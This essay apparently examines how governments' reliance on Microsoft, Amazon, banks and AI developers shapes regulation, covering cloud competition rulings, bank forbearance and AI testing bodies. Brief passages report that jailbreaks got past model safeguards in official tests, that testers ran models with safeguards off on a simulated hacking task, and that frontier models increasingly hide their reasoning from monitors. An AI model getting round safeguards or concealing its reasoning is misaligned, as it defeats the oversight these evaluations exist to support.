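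At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised $150 million in technical services. ProPublica reports that Microsoft also offered agencies its premium licence, the G5, free for up to a year, and sent consultants to install it. At retail, the G5 cost nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many agencies had, and Microsoft had been trying for years to sell them the upgrade, with little success.

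The consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the software and trained the staff. Former salespeople said Microsoft expected few customers to undo that work when the free period ended. The salespeople had also told agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the G5 upgrade made redundant. One former salesman estimated that a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen or more suppliers.

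Every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, went on to pay for the G5 in 2022 and 2023, according to the former salespeople. Many civilian agencies did the same.

Microsoft said its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The department's chief information officer at the time, John Sherman, also said the software worked and denied favouring the company. The 2023 intrusion partly supports this defence, because the State Department used a logging feature of the G5 to catch the hackers. But the Board thought cloud firms should provide such logs to everyone at no extra charge.

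Most of ProPublica's sources on the sales strategy were anonymous, and Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman who spoke on the record, now works for a competitor. Still, their account fits what agencies did. The Defense Department had resisted the G5 for years because of its cost and began paying only after its staff had used it. The SolarWinds attack, which Microsoft called a wake-up call, may have caused part of that change.

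The government may have had the legal power to respond. James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that Microsoft's offer might have broken the rule against gifts from contractors, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. He thought debarment highly unlikely for a company of Microsoft's size. That is only one person's prediction, and there is a simpler reason for leniency. The White House had asked for the help, so officials would have struggled to punish Microsoft for providing it.

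Based on the episode, ProPublica later advised federal agencies to be wary of free offers when buying AI. The one-dollar AI deals followed a similar pattern. But Microsoft's offer worked partly by removing the alternatives, whereas several AI developers made one-dollar offers at about the same time, so an agency could try one model without giving up the others.

### Britain's warning about its own position

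In 2024 the press obtained a paper in which Britain's Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, warned that the government was losing its bargaining power over cloud providers. The office said that within a decade the public sector could face "the end of its ability to negotiate ...", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. IT Brew also covered the paper in *Cloud lock-in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government, report warns* (2024). The warning is unusually direct evidence, because a government seldom admits to a weak position while still negotiating. But it was a forecast, and officials who want more central control over purchasing have reason to make the outlook sound grim.

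The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), citing an analysis by Computer Weekly, reports that 95% of British public bodies spent money on the big American clouds in 2023/24. The share was 99% when the count included spending on other companies' software that runs on those clouds.

A lack of expertise may also weaken the government's position. The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) put public spending on digital technology at £14 billion or more a year. The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates deals for the whole public sector, had 120 people focused on digital commercial work. Comparing these figures overstates the problem because departments also have their own buyers, but a government short of skilled negotiators could get poor terms even in a competitive market.

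### What the CMA found and did

Customers in Britain spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition in this market was not working well. The CMA's market share figures cover Britain and the European Economic Area, and separate infrastructure (basic computing and storage) from platforms (tools for building and running software).

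| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 | Platforms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year, though it offered this as an illustration, not an estimate.

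The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations into whether to give both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services. A 2024 law lets the CMA impose binding rules on how companies with that status behave. The inquiry considered this the only effective remedy.

The board chose a softer course in March 2026. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to give British customers who switch providers at least 180 days to move their data out free of charge. They also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers move data between clouds they are using together, and to link their data centres directly. The CMA cannot enforce these promises as it could a formal requirement, but both companies agreed to write the new fee terms into customers' contracts, so customers can enforce those terms.

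Megan Kirkwood points out in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) that several of the companies' promises match duties they already had under the EU's Data Act. Critics doubted that the companies would keep voluntary promises, while Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic".

The CMA could have opened the investigations its own inquiry recommended, so a lack of legal powers cannot explain why it held back. The board said it wanted results quickly, and it was also following a government instruction to use its powers in ways that support growth. Kirkwood describes pressure from ministers whose growth plans rely on large technology companies, and concern about the CMA's independence under its chair, Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive. Gurr took no part in the cloud decision.

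The ministers' pressure concerns investment, so it is closer to Lindblom's structural power than to dependence. As a customer, the British government had reason to want stronger action, because easier switching would lower its own bills. Dependence therefore works differently in competition policy than it might in AI safety, where a rule that delays new models may inconvenience agencies that rely on the suppliers.

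The CMA saw no real progress on Microsoft's software licensing, so in May 2026 it opened a strategic market status investigation into the company's business software, including Windows and Office. In June, Computer Weekly reported that 25 organisations supported giving Microsoft this status (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). The CMA proposed the designation in October and must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*). Possible measures include limits on how Microsoft bundles its products (Telecompaper, *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*).

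The British case is good evidence against the idea that regulators spare the suppliers their governments need most. Microsoft's software is central to the British public sector's computing, and Microsoft is the company that now faces binding rules. In October the CMA said Amazon and Microsoft could do more on cloud services, and in November it began collecting further evidence from developers, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

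### Inquiries elsewhere

Other governments that use the same suppliers have also acted against them. The EU's Data Act bans switching fees from 2027 and forbids providers from creating contractual or technical obstacles for customers who leave. The European Commission is considering whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under its strictest digital competition rules. Brazil and Japan have opened inquiries into Microsoft, according to the CMA. Under President Biden, the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Microsoft's licensing.

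Inquiries can end without a penalty, so their number does not prove that regulators are tough. The Data Act is stronger evidence, because it is binding law that European governments adopted while relying heavily on American clouds. But regulating foreign companies may have been easier for them than regulating domestic ones would be for Washington. Foreign ownership gave them another reason to want to be able to leave those providers, since American law can require US companies to hand over data stored abroad.

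### The same companies behind the AI

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have power over the supply of AI. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The developers rent computing power from the cloud companies and sell their models through them.

An agency can have several AI developers and still depend on one company. If it gets both ChatGPT and Claude through Microsoft, it can replace either model easily, but a failure or dispute at Microsoft could cut off both. If it gets ChatGPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon, it has a backup host as well as a backup model. Officials often miss this difference because they count developers when they talk about avoiding lock-in.

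Bundling could extend cloud lock-in to AI. Kirkwood reports that Britain has a five-year agreement with Microsoft that gives public bodies discounts on Office, Azure and the Copilot assistant together. A department that already has Copilot in its word processor has less reason to pay for a rival, even a better one. The CMA gave this as a reason to investigate Microsoft's software now, before companies and public bodies have settled on their AI tools. In 2025 it had found that AI was not yet affecting competition between cloud providers much, but it expected the effect to grow as customers came to care more about AI.

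These investments also give the cloud companies a reason to oppose safety rules for AI. If a testing requirement delayed a new version of Claude, Amazon would lose sales from hosting it and perhaps some of the value of its stake in Anthropic. But Amazon does not always protect Anthropic, since a warning from Amazon led to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June.

Concentration could help a regulator with the right powers, because it would have only a handful of cloud companies to supervise. Those companies run much of the computing that frontier models depend on, so a law could require them to report serious incidents or to stop hosting a model that failed a safety test. But an order to one of them could also interrupt the government's own email, records and AI tools.

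## What banking shows

Governments have depended on large banks for far longer than on cloud providers or AI developers. A big bank's failure can freeze payments and lending across the economy. Banks also buy government bonds and trade them with other investors, which helps the state borrow cheaply. Unlike cloud companies, however, banks have supervisors who can set their capital requirements, inspect their books and close them. Banking is therefore a test of how dependence affects regulators who already have strong powers.

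### How dependence turns into leniency

A supervisor who finds that a large bank is insolvent ought to take it over or close it. But closing it would hurt depositors, borrowers and other banks at once, while the harm from waiting comes later, when a different official may be in charge. Economists call a bank "too big to fail" when the government would probably rescue it to avoid the damage from closing it. Letting an insolvent bank keep operating is called forbearance, and it can make the eventual losses larger. The bank's shareholders have little left to lose, so they may prefer risky loans that could save them, and the state will probably pay if the loans go bad.

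Government borrowing creates a different pressure, because a state with large debts needs investors to buy its bonds and dealers to trade them even in a panic. If a safety rule makes it expensive for banks to do either, the finance ministry has a reason to want the rule relaxed. The European Central Bank's defence of the repo market, which Braun described, followed similar logic.

### Too many to fail

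Supervisors may be even more reluctant to act when many banks are in trouble. *Too Many to Fail* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) tested this by following the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. Those 40 banks had lost an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, which suggests that officials had let many of them run losses for several years.

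Brown and Dinç estimated how likely a government was to intervene in a failing bank at a given time if it had not already done so. They controlled for the bank's capital and profits, the state of the economy and whether the country was in a banking crisis. The rate of intervention was about 15% to 40% higher when the other banks were fairly healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were fairly weak (at the 25th), which suggests that officials considered the condition of other banks as well as the failing one.

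The effect was stronger for larger banks, and weaker where the government had a budget surplus or only a small deficit. Cost would explain the budget result, because a government has to pay for a takeover immediately and may wait if it is short of money. The study found no evidence that officials were waiting to protect other banks that had lent to the failing one, or to avoid alarming the public. But its measures of both motives were rough. For example, it used annual balance sheets to track lending between banks, although these loans often last only one night.

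Forbearance can also have causes unrelated to dependence. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list several from earlier research, including supervisors' desire to hide their past mistakes and elected officials' fear of losing their jobs. Brown and Dinç had already found that governments were less likely to seize banks shortly before elections. Their study also counts only takeovers and closures, so a government that quietly lent a bank money or restricted its business would appear to have done nothing.

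For AI, the study suggests that having several suppliers helps a regulator only if they don't all have the same problem. If only Claude had a dangerous flaw, a regulator could withdraw it while agencies moved to ChatGPT or Gemini. But if every leading model had the flaw, withdrawing them all would leave agencies with nothing to switch to, so the regulator might withdraw none. Corrigan's concern that similar models could share blind spots therefore applies to enforcement too.

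### Why HSBC did not have to plead guilty

A bank's importance can also protect it when it breaks the law. In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted violating American laws on money laundering and sanctions. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its US subsidiary, and the wider group had let through about $660 million in payments that sanctions prohibited. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would drop its charges if the bank kept to the terms. HSBC did not plead guilty, and prosecutors charged none of its executives.

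*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff that the committee did not formally adopt, reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. In early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended seeking a guilty plea. On 10 September, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, warning that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

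American and British officials discussed the case by phone the next day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that after a guilty plea it would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter, its licence to operate as a bank. British regulators said that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered them the deferred agreement.

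Holder seemed to confirm the committee staff's suspicion in March 2013, when he told senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". After heavy criticism, he told a House committee in May that people had misconstrued this remark. He said that "banks are not too big to jail", and that prosecutors had to consider harm to innocent people but would bring any case they could prove.

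The emails fit Holder's first statement better. Lack of proof was probably not the obstacle, since HSBC admitted the facts in the settlement. But members of the party opposing Holder's administration wrote the report, and the Justice Department gave them none of its records on the decision. The emails show that officials worried about the financial system, but they don't record Holder's reasons.

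Nobody seems to have measured the danger either. David Cohen, a Treasury official, testified that when the Justice Department asked what effect a prosecution might have, the Treasury said it could not give a meaningful assessment. An agency that has not worked out how much it relies on an AI model could be just as easily deterred from acting against the developer.

Prosecutors later became bolder. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to other offences in 2014, after American officials made sure the banks could keep operating. TD Bank, a smaller bank than HSBC, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024. The prospect of convicting HSBC in 2012 was frightening largely because the bank might have lost its charter. Once officials could convict a bank without closing it, size gave banks less protection. But a guilty plea is also a milder punishment when the bank stays in business.

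### The leverage ratio and the government's debt

When regulators changed a bank capital rule in 2025, one of their stated reasons was the government's need for banks to trade its debt. Capital is roughly the money that shareholders have at stake in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the state have to. Most capital rules require more of it for riskier assets, but this one, the supplementary leverage ratio, requires the same percentage for everything, including US government bonds (Treasuries). It protects against banks and regulators misjudging the risks.

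A rule that regulators adopted in 2014 required America's largest banking groups to hold capital worth 5% of their total exposure (their assets plus certain other commitments), and their deposit-taking banks to hold 6%. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) replaces these requirements with 3% plus a buffer that depends on the group's importance to the financial system. For deposit-taking banks, the buffer cannot exceed 1%. A deposit-taking bank with $1 trillion of exposure now needs at most $40 billion of capital, down from $60 billion, unless another rule requires more.

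Staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that the change would cut required capital in the main deposit-taking banks by $219 billion, or 28%, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The cut for their parent companies would be $13 billion, or less than 2%, because other capital rules would still apply to them.

Under a flat ratio, a bank needs as much capital to hold a Treasury bond as to make a risky loan that pays far more interest. It therefore has less reason to trade Treasuries, which earn little and are worthwhile only in large volumes. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* (Powell, 2025), the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called banks' role in the Treasury market essential. In a statement with the same title (Bowman, 2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she expected the change to make the Fed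 less likely to have to rescue the market in a crisis.

The figures support part of this case. Between 2014 and 2024, Treasuries held outside the Fed grew by 139% to $24 trillion, while the total assets of the main dealers, most of which belong to large banks, grew by only 29%.

Some officials were also open about the government's interest as a borrower. In April 2025 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the change as a way to lower long-term interest rates and expected it to create "a new buyer for Treasury securities" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Stephen Miran, a Fed governor, wanted to leave Treasuries out of the ratio altogether. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Miran (2025) gave as one reason that the government could then borrow at better prices. The regulators told critics that supporting more government borrowing was not the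 rule's primary purpose, and said they wanted the ratio to act as a backstop to the risk-based rules, as they had originally intended.

Two Fed governors opposed the final rule. Michael Barr pointed out that most Treasury trading takes place in broker-dealers, which are separate companies within a banking group, while most of the capital reduction was in the deposit-taking banks. He predicted that the groups would mostly pay the freed capital to shareholders or put it into more profitable activities (Barr 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*). Lisa Cook accepted a looser rule for the parent companies but doubted that money held elsewhere in a group, such as in a foreign affiliate, would reach a failing bank in time. She also warned that several reasonable cuts could together be dangerous (Cook 2025, statement on the same rule).

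Barr's doubts have some early support. *US banks show little risk shift after eSLR relief* reports that most of the largest banks adopted the new ratio early but showed little sign of a broad shift towards low-risk assets in the first quarter of 2026. One quarter is too short to settle the question, and the main benefit Bowman expected would appear only in a crisis.

The change is better evidence than any federal action on AI that dependence can weaken a safety rule, because senior officials named the government's needs among their reasons. But those needs were not the only motive. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, praised the rule for undoing harmful policy decisions made after 2008, which suggests a more general dislike of those reforms. Protecting the Treasury market also benefits more than the government and the banks, since a breakdown would hurt pension funds and ordinary borrowers.

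Such relief can also be temporary. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the Treasury market, regulators excluded Treasuries from the ratio for about a year. They let the exclusion expire on schedule in March 2021, although the government was still borrowing heavily.

### The rules that followed the 2008 crisis

The banking reforms after 2008 are the best evidence that a dependent government can regulate strictly. Governments had just rescued large banks because letting them fail would have done too much damage, and they needed the survivors to keep lending, but they still imposed much tougher rules.

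The largest banks must now hold extra capital, called a surcharge, which regulators base on factors such as a bank's size, its links to other institutions and how hard it would be to replace. The more the economy depends on a bank, therefore, the stricter the rule it faces. In annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set its capital requirement. Large banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how the authorities could wind them down without a public rescue.

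The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It found that their benefits outweighed their costs and that they had made large banks more resilient and easier to wind down, though obstacles to doing so remained. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 weakened but did not end the belief that the government would always rescue the biggest banks, according to the American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*.

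The run on Credit Suisse in March 2023 tested the reforms. It was one of the world's most important banks, it met its capital requirements, and the Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan. The government instead used emergency powers to arrange the bank's sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs. The government also guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank provided huge loans. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that winding the bank up under the plan would have been legal but done considerable economic damage.

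So Switzerland had the power to let a large bank fail and chose not to use it. The sale also left the country dependent on one even larger bank, UBS. Yet in June 2025 the government proposed making UBS hold up to about $26 billion more capital, over the bank's objections. Switzerland's dependence limited what it would do in an emergency but did not stop it from seeking stricter rules afterward.

A crisis makes such rules easier to impose for several reasons. Before 2008, banks could dispute forecasts of what weak supervision would cost. Afterwards the cost appeared in public accounts, and voters were angry about it. Many banks had survived only with public help, so they could hardly threaten to walk away from negotiations. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, a breakdown would have hurt them at least as much as the government. Governments also agreed common standards through the Basel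 Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, which reduced the fear that strict rules would send business abroad.

The effect seems to fade, however. Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018, mainly for smaller and mid-sized banks, and regulators loosened the leverage ratio in 2025. An AI accident might also give a government less bargaining power than the banking crisis did. An accident could make leniency unpopular, but a developer with plenty of cash would not need a public rescue and could afford to resist new rules.

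### Oversight of banks' technology suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some of the technology companies that banks rely on. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that banks' growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other suppliers could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). A law passed in 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The Bank of England and two other financial regulators then oversee that supplier's services to the financial industry.

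The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Banks are still responsible for managing their own suppliers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

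The European Union has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. That November, European regulators published a first list of 19 critical suppliers, which also included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. That order would be hard to give because the banks would bear much of the cost.

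Google, which develops frontier models, is on both lists, but because of its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among Britain's first four designations or the EU's first 19. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). The argument for designating AI providers is getting stronger. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

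These regimes are good evidence that reliance on a supplier can be a reason to regulate it. The British government put Amazon and Microsoft under new supervision even though it depends heavily on both for its own computing. But the rules are meant only to keep financial services running during failures and cyberattacks. If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the company would have to show that it could restore ChatGPT for banks after an outage. It could do that and still release a model that helped criminals break into other companies.

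### What AI regulators lack

Bank supervisors could take all these measures because they had legal powers that AI regulators mostly lack. American law requires them to set capital standards. It also limits how lenient they can be through a system called prompt corrective action, which requires them to impose increasingly severe restrictions on an insured bank as its capital falls below set levels. No federal law specifies what officials must do when a frontier model fails a safety test.

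Bank supervisors also know far more about the companies they oversee than AI regulators do. The OCC stations examiners at the largest national banks year-round, where they can question staff and read internal records. American banks file detailed accounts every quarter, and the main Treasury dealers report their holdings confidentially. Regulators could use this information to estimate how much capital the new leverage ratio would release, and Barr could use the same estimate to argue against it. AI regulators have no measure as well established as a capital ratio, and little history for judging how often models cause serious harm.

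Bank regulators practiced forbearance despite having these advantages, so an AI regulator with fewer powers and less information might be more lenient, and outsiders would find it harder to detect the leniency. But AI regulators have less to fear from acting. A bank run can spread to other banks within hours, whereas civilian agencies kept working after they lost access to Claude in 2026.

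## Regulators who need the firms' cooperation

The two main bodies that test frontier models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, have to ask developers for what they need, and the developers can refuse. A bank examiner, by contrast, can demand to see a bank's records. Neither testing body can make or enforce a safety rule, but a regulator with those powers would probably rely on tests like theirs.

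Testers can't switch between AI developers the way the Pentagon can. A military planner who loses access to Claude can learn to use ChatGPT, but a tester who wants to know whether the next Claude could break into a power company's computer systems needs access to that model, which only Anthropic can provide.

### What testers need from developers

Customers get a model after its release, with its safeguards on. Testers need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them, and they need it early to influence the release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

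A joint British and American report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows why this access matters. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off. With an ordinary subscription, they would have met more refusals and might have underestimated how well those models can hack.

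Developers also hold information that testing a model may not reveal. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canadian MPs that independent experts need to know what data and methods a company used in training and how it monitors customers' use of its models. He said companies used to publish most of their research but now release very little, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

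Governments also struggle to hire experts. Krueger said that AI companies can pay much more than governments because investors expect enormous profits, and that closing the talent gap would take a long time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and lists tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as watching for illegal uses of its models. But Ball also notes that so few companies build frontier models that the state could follow their work without expanding hugely. Checking a company's safety claims takes far fewer people than building its models.

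Finally, some public bodies need the models themselves as tools. An agency that defends computer networks wants the best available model for finding flaws, and a regulator might use one to search thousands of pages of test results. If the regulator used Claude to investigate Anthropic, it would rely on the company for both the information and the tool for analyzing it.

### The American testing centre

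CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached new agreements in May 2026. No federal law requires any of them to submit a model.

In August the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that the June executive order had called for, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in September that officials had not published the framework, so the public could not tell what developers had agreed to hand over (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

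A developer still has good reason to cooperate, because the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. The government therefore gets access partly through powers unrelated to testing.

The centre has published at least one finding that a large American developer would not have liked. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards. More recently, its best-known work has been on Chinese models. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the centre for exposing security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

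Budd wrote because the centre had reportedly stopped publishing. In June Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, so the pause did not cover everything. But in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

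Critics quoted in that story worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. But the reported order came from the administration, and by August at least one developer, OpenAI, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may prefer a competent federal tester to 50 different state laws, so OpenAI's request does not prove that it would welcome harsh findings.

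The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer. Hiring them raises concerns about their loyalties, but the government has far fewer candidates without them.

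In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some people told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, because its budget is $10 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

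The centre relies on developers for the models it tests, but its silence since June seems to have more to do with the White House than with the developers. The government that runs a testing body can undermine its independence, and so can the companies whose models it tests.

### Britain's access to American models

Britain set up its institute after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023. It has about eight times the American centre's budget, or roughly $80 million a year. It too has no legal right to test a model.

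The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and in December announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. These arrangements aren't legally binding and cover much more than testing. OpenAI's includes the use of its models in public services, possible investment in British data centres, and sharing technical information with the institute. A harsh finding about OpenAI could therefore embarrass other departments that want its products or investment. That is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that anyone has held back a report.

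The institute has published bad news about the industry. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it disguised their names, so no single company had to answer for the result. Its November 2024 report with the Americans did name Claude. In December 2026 the institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

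The institute's access also depended on the US government. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. The institute usually tests such models before release, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share them until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites Politico's account of the request and notes that Anthropic had not submitted a model for the second time that month. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

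The administration reversed the policy within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In the meantime, the institute could have tested the public versions, as any customer could, but that would have been too late to affect their release.

After the June order, both companies had reason to do as the White House asked, and Britain had no comparable way to punish them. A British law requiring early access would help if a developer preferred not to share. It would help less if Washington formally forbade sharing, because the developer would then have to break one country's rules. But the September request was informal, and a legal duty to Britain would have given a company a defensible reason to decline it.

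### CISA's wait for Mythos

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and helps power companies, banks and other essential services defend theirs. It does not regulate AI developers, but in 2026 it needed Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

CISA was not among the organisations that got Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *Scoop*, although the NSA had it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA got full access in early June, about two months after launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear rules for how the agency should use it. By July, CISA was using Mythos to look for bugs in government software, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

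CISA's delay in getting the model may have been mostly the government's doing rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities by April, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials still negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

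The case does show that when a model is too dangerous to sell openly, the developer decides who gets access first. Anthropic drew up the first list of users, and the country's main civilian cyber defence agency was not on it. A developer that wanted to put pressure on such an agency could give it access last.

CISA also helps develop the classified hacking test under the June executive order, so, like the NSA, it has a say in assessing models it wants for its own work. There is no sign that CISA has treated Anthropic leniently, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

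### How companies influence officials

Dependence is only one way developers can affect policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), before most of the federal deals described above. They counted a policy as the result of capture only if it harmed the public interest and companies had brought it about by influencing policymakers.

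| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby legislators and officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape which research and researchers get attention | 10 |
| Information management | Control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |

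The experts were most worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Their answers reflect what informed people believed in 2024 but don't measure how often each channel of capture worked. None of the 17 experts represented the industry.

Wei and colleagues list 15 channels, including political donations and jobs for former officials, but not a government's own need for a company's products. Their definition of capture also excludes any policy that arises without influence from industry, even if it benefits companies. If an official drops a testing rule because the agency needs the next model, without hearing from any developer, that isn't capture by their definition, though Lindblom would have recognised it as business power.

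Later events support the concern about information. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they choose. That overstates the case, because CAISI and the British institute also test models. But most of the American results are unpublished, so the public often has only the developer's version. After the June shutdown, for example, it was Anthropic that announced the government testers' favourable verdict on its safeguards.

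More recently, the administration removed Burns as director of CAISI because of his links to an AI developer. This fits the 2024 picture less well, since one would expect an agency captured by companies to have a director whom a developer liked.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain's Labour government promised legislation in July 2024 covering the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Britain has no independent frontier developer, so it would be regulating companies that answer mainly to another government.

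Dependence on the models does not explain how the delay began. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government had signed its agreement with Anthropic only days earlier and would not sign one with OpenAI for months. Few British officials could have been relying on a frontier model for essential work by then.

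The Guardian's account suggests that ministers also wanted to stay on good terms with Washington and attract investment. These motives are hard to separate because the same bill could have upset both the White House and the companies. If ministers had cared only about investment, they could have offered developers a light and predictable law. Waiting to see what Trump would do makes more sense if they feared a quarrel with the United States, which could also have spread to trade.

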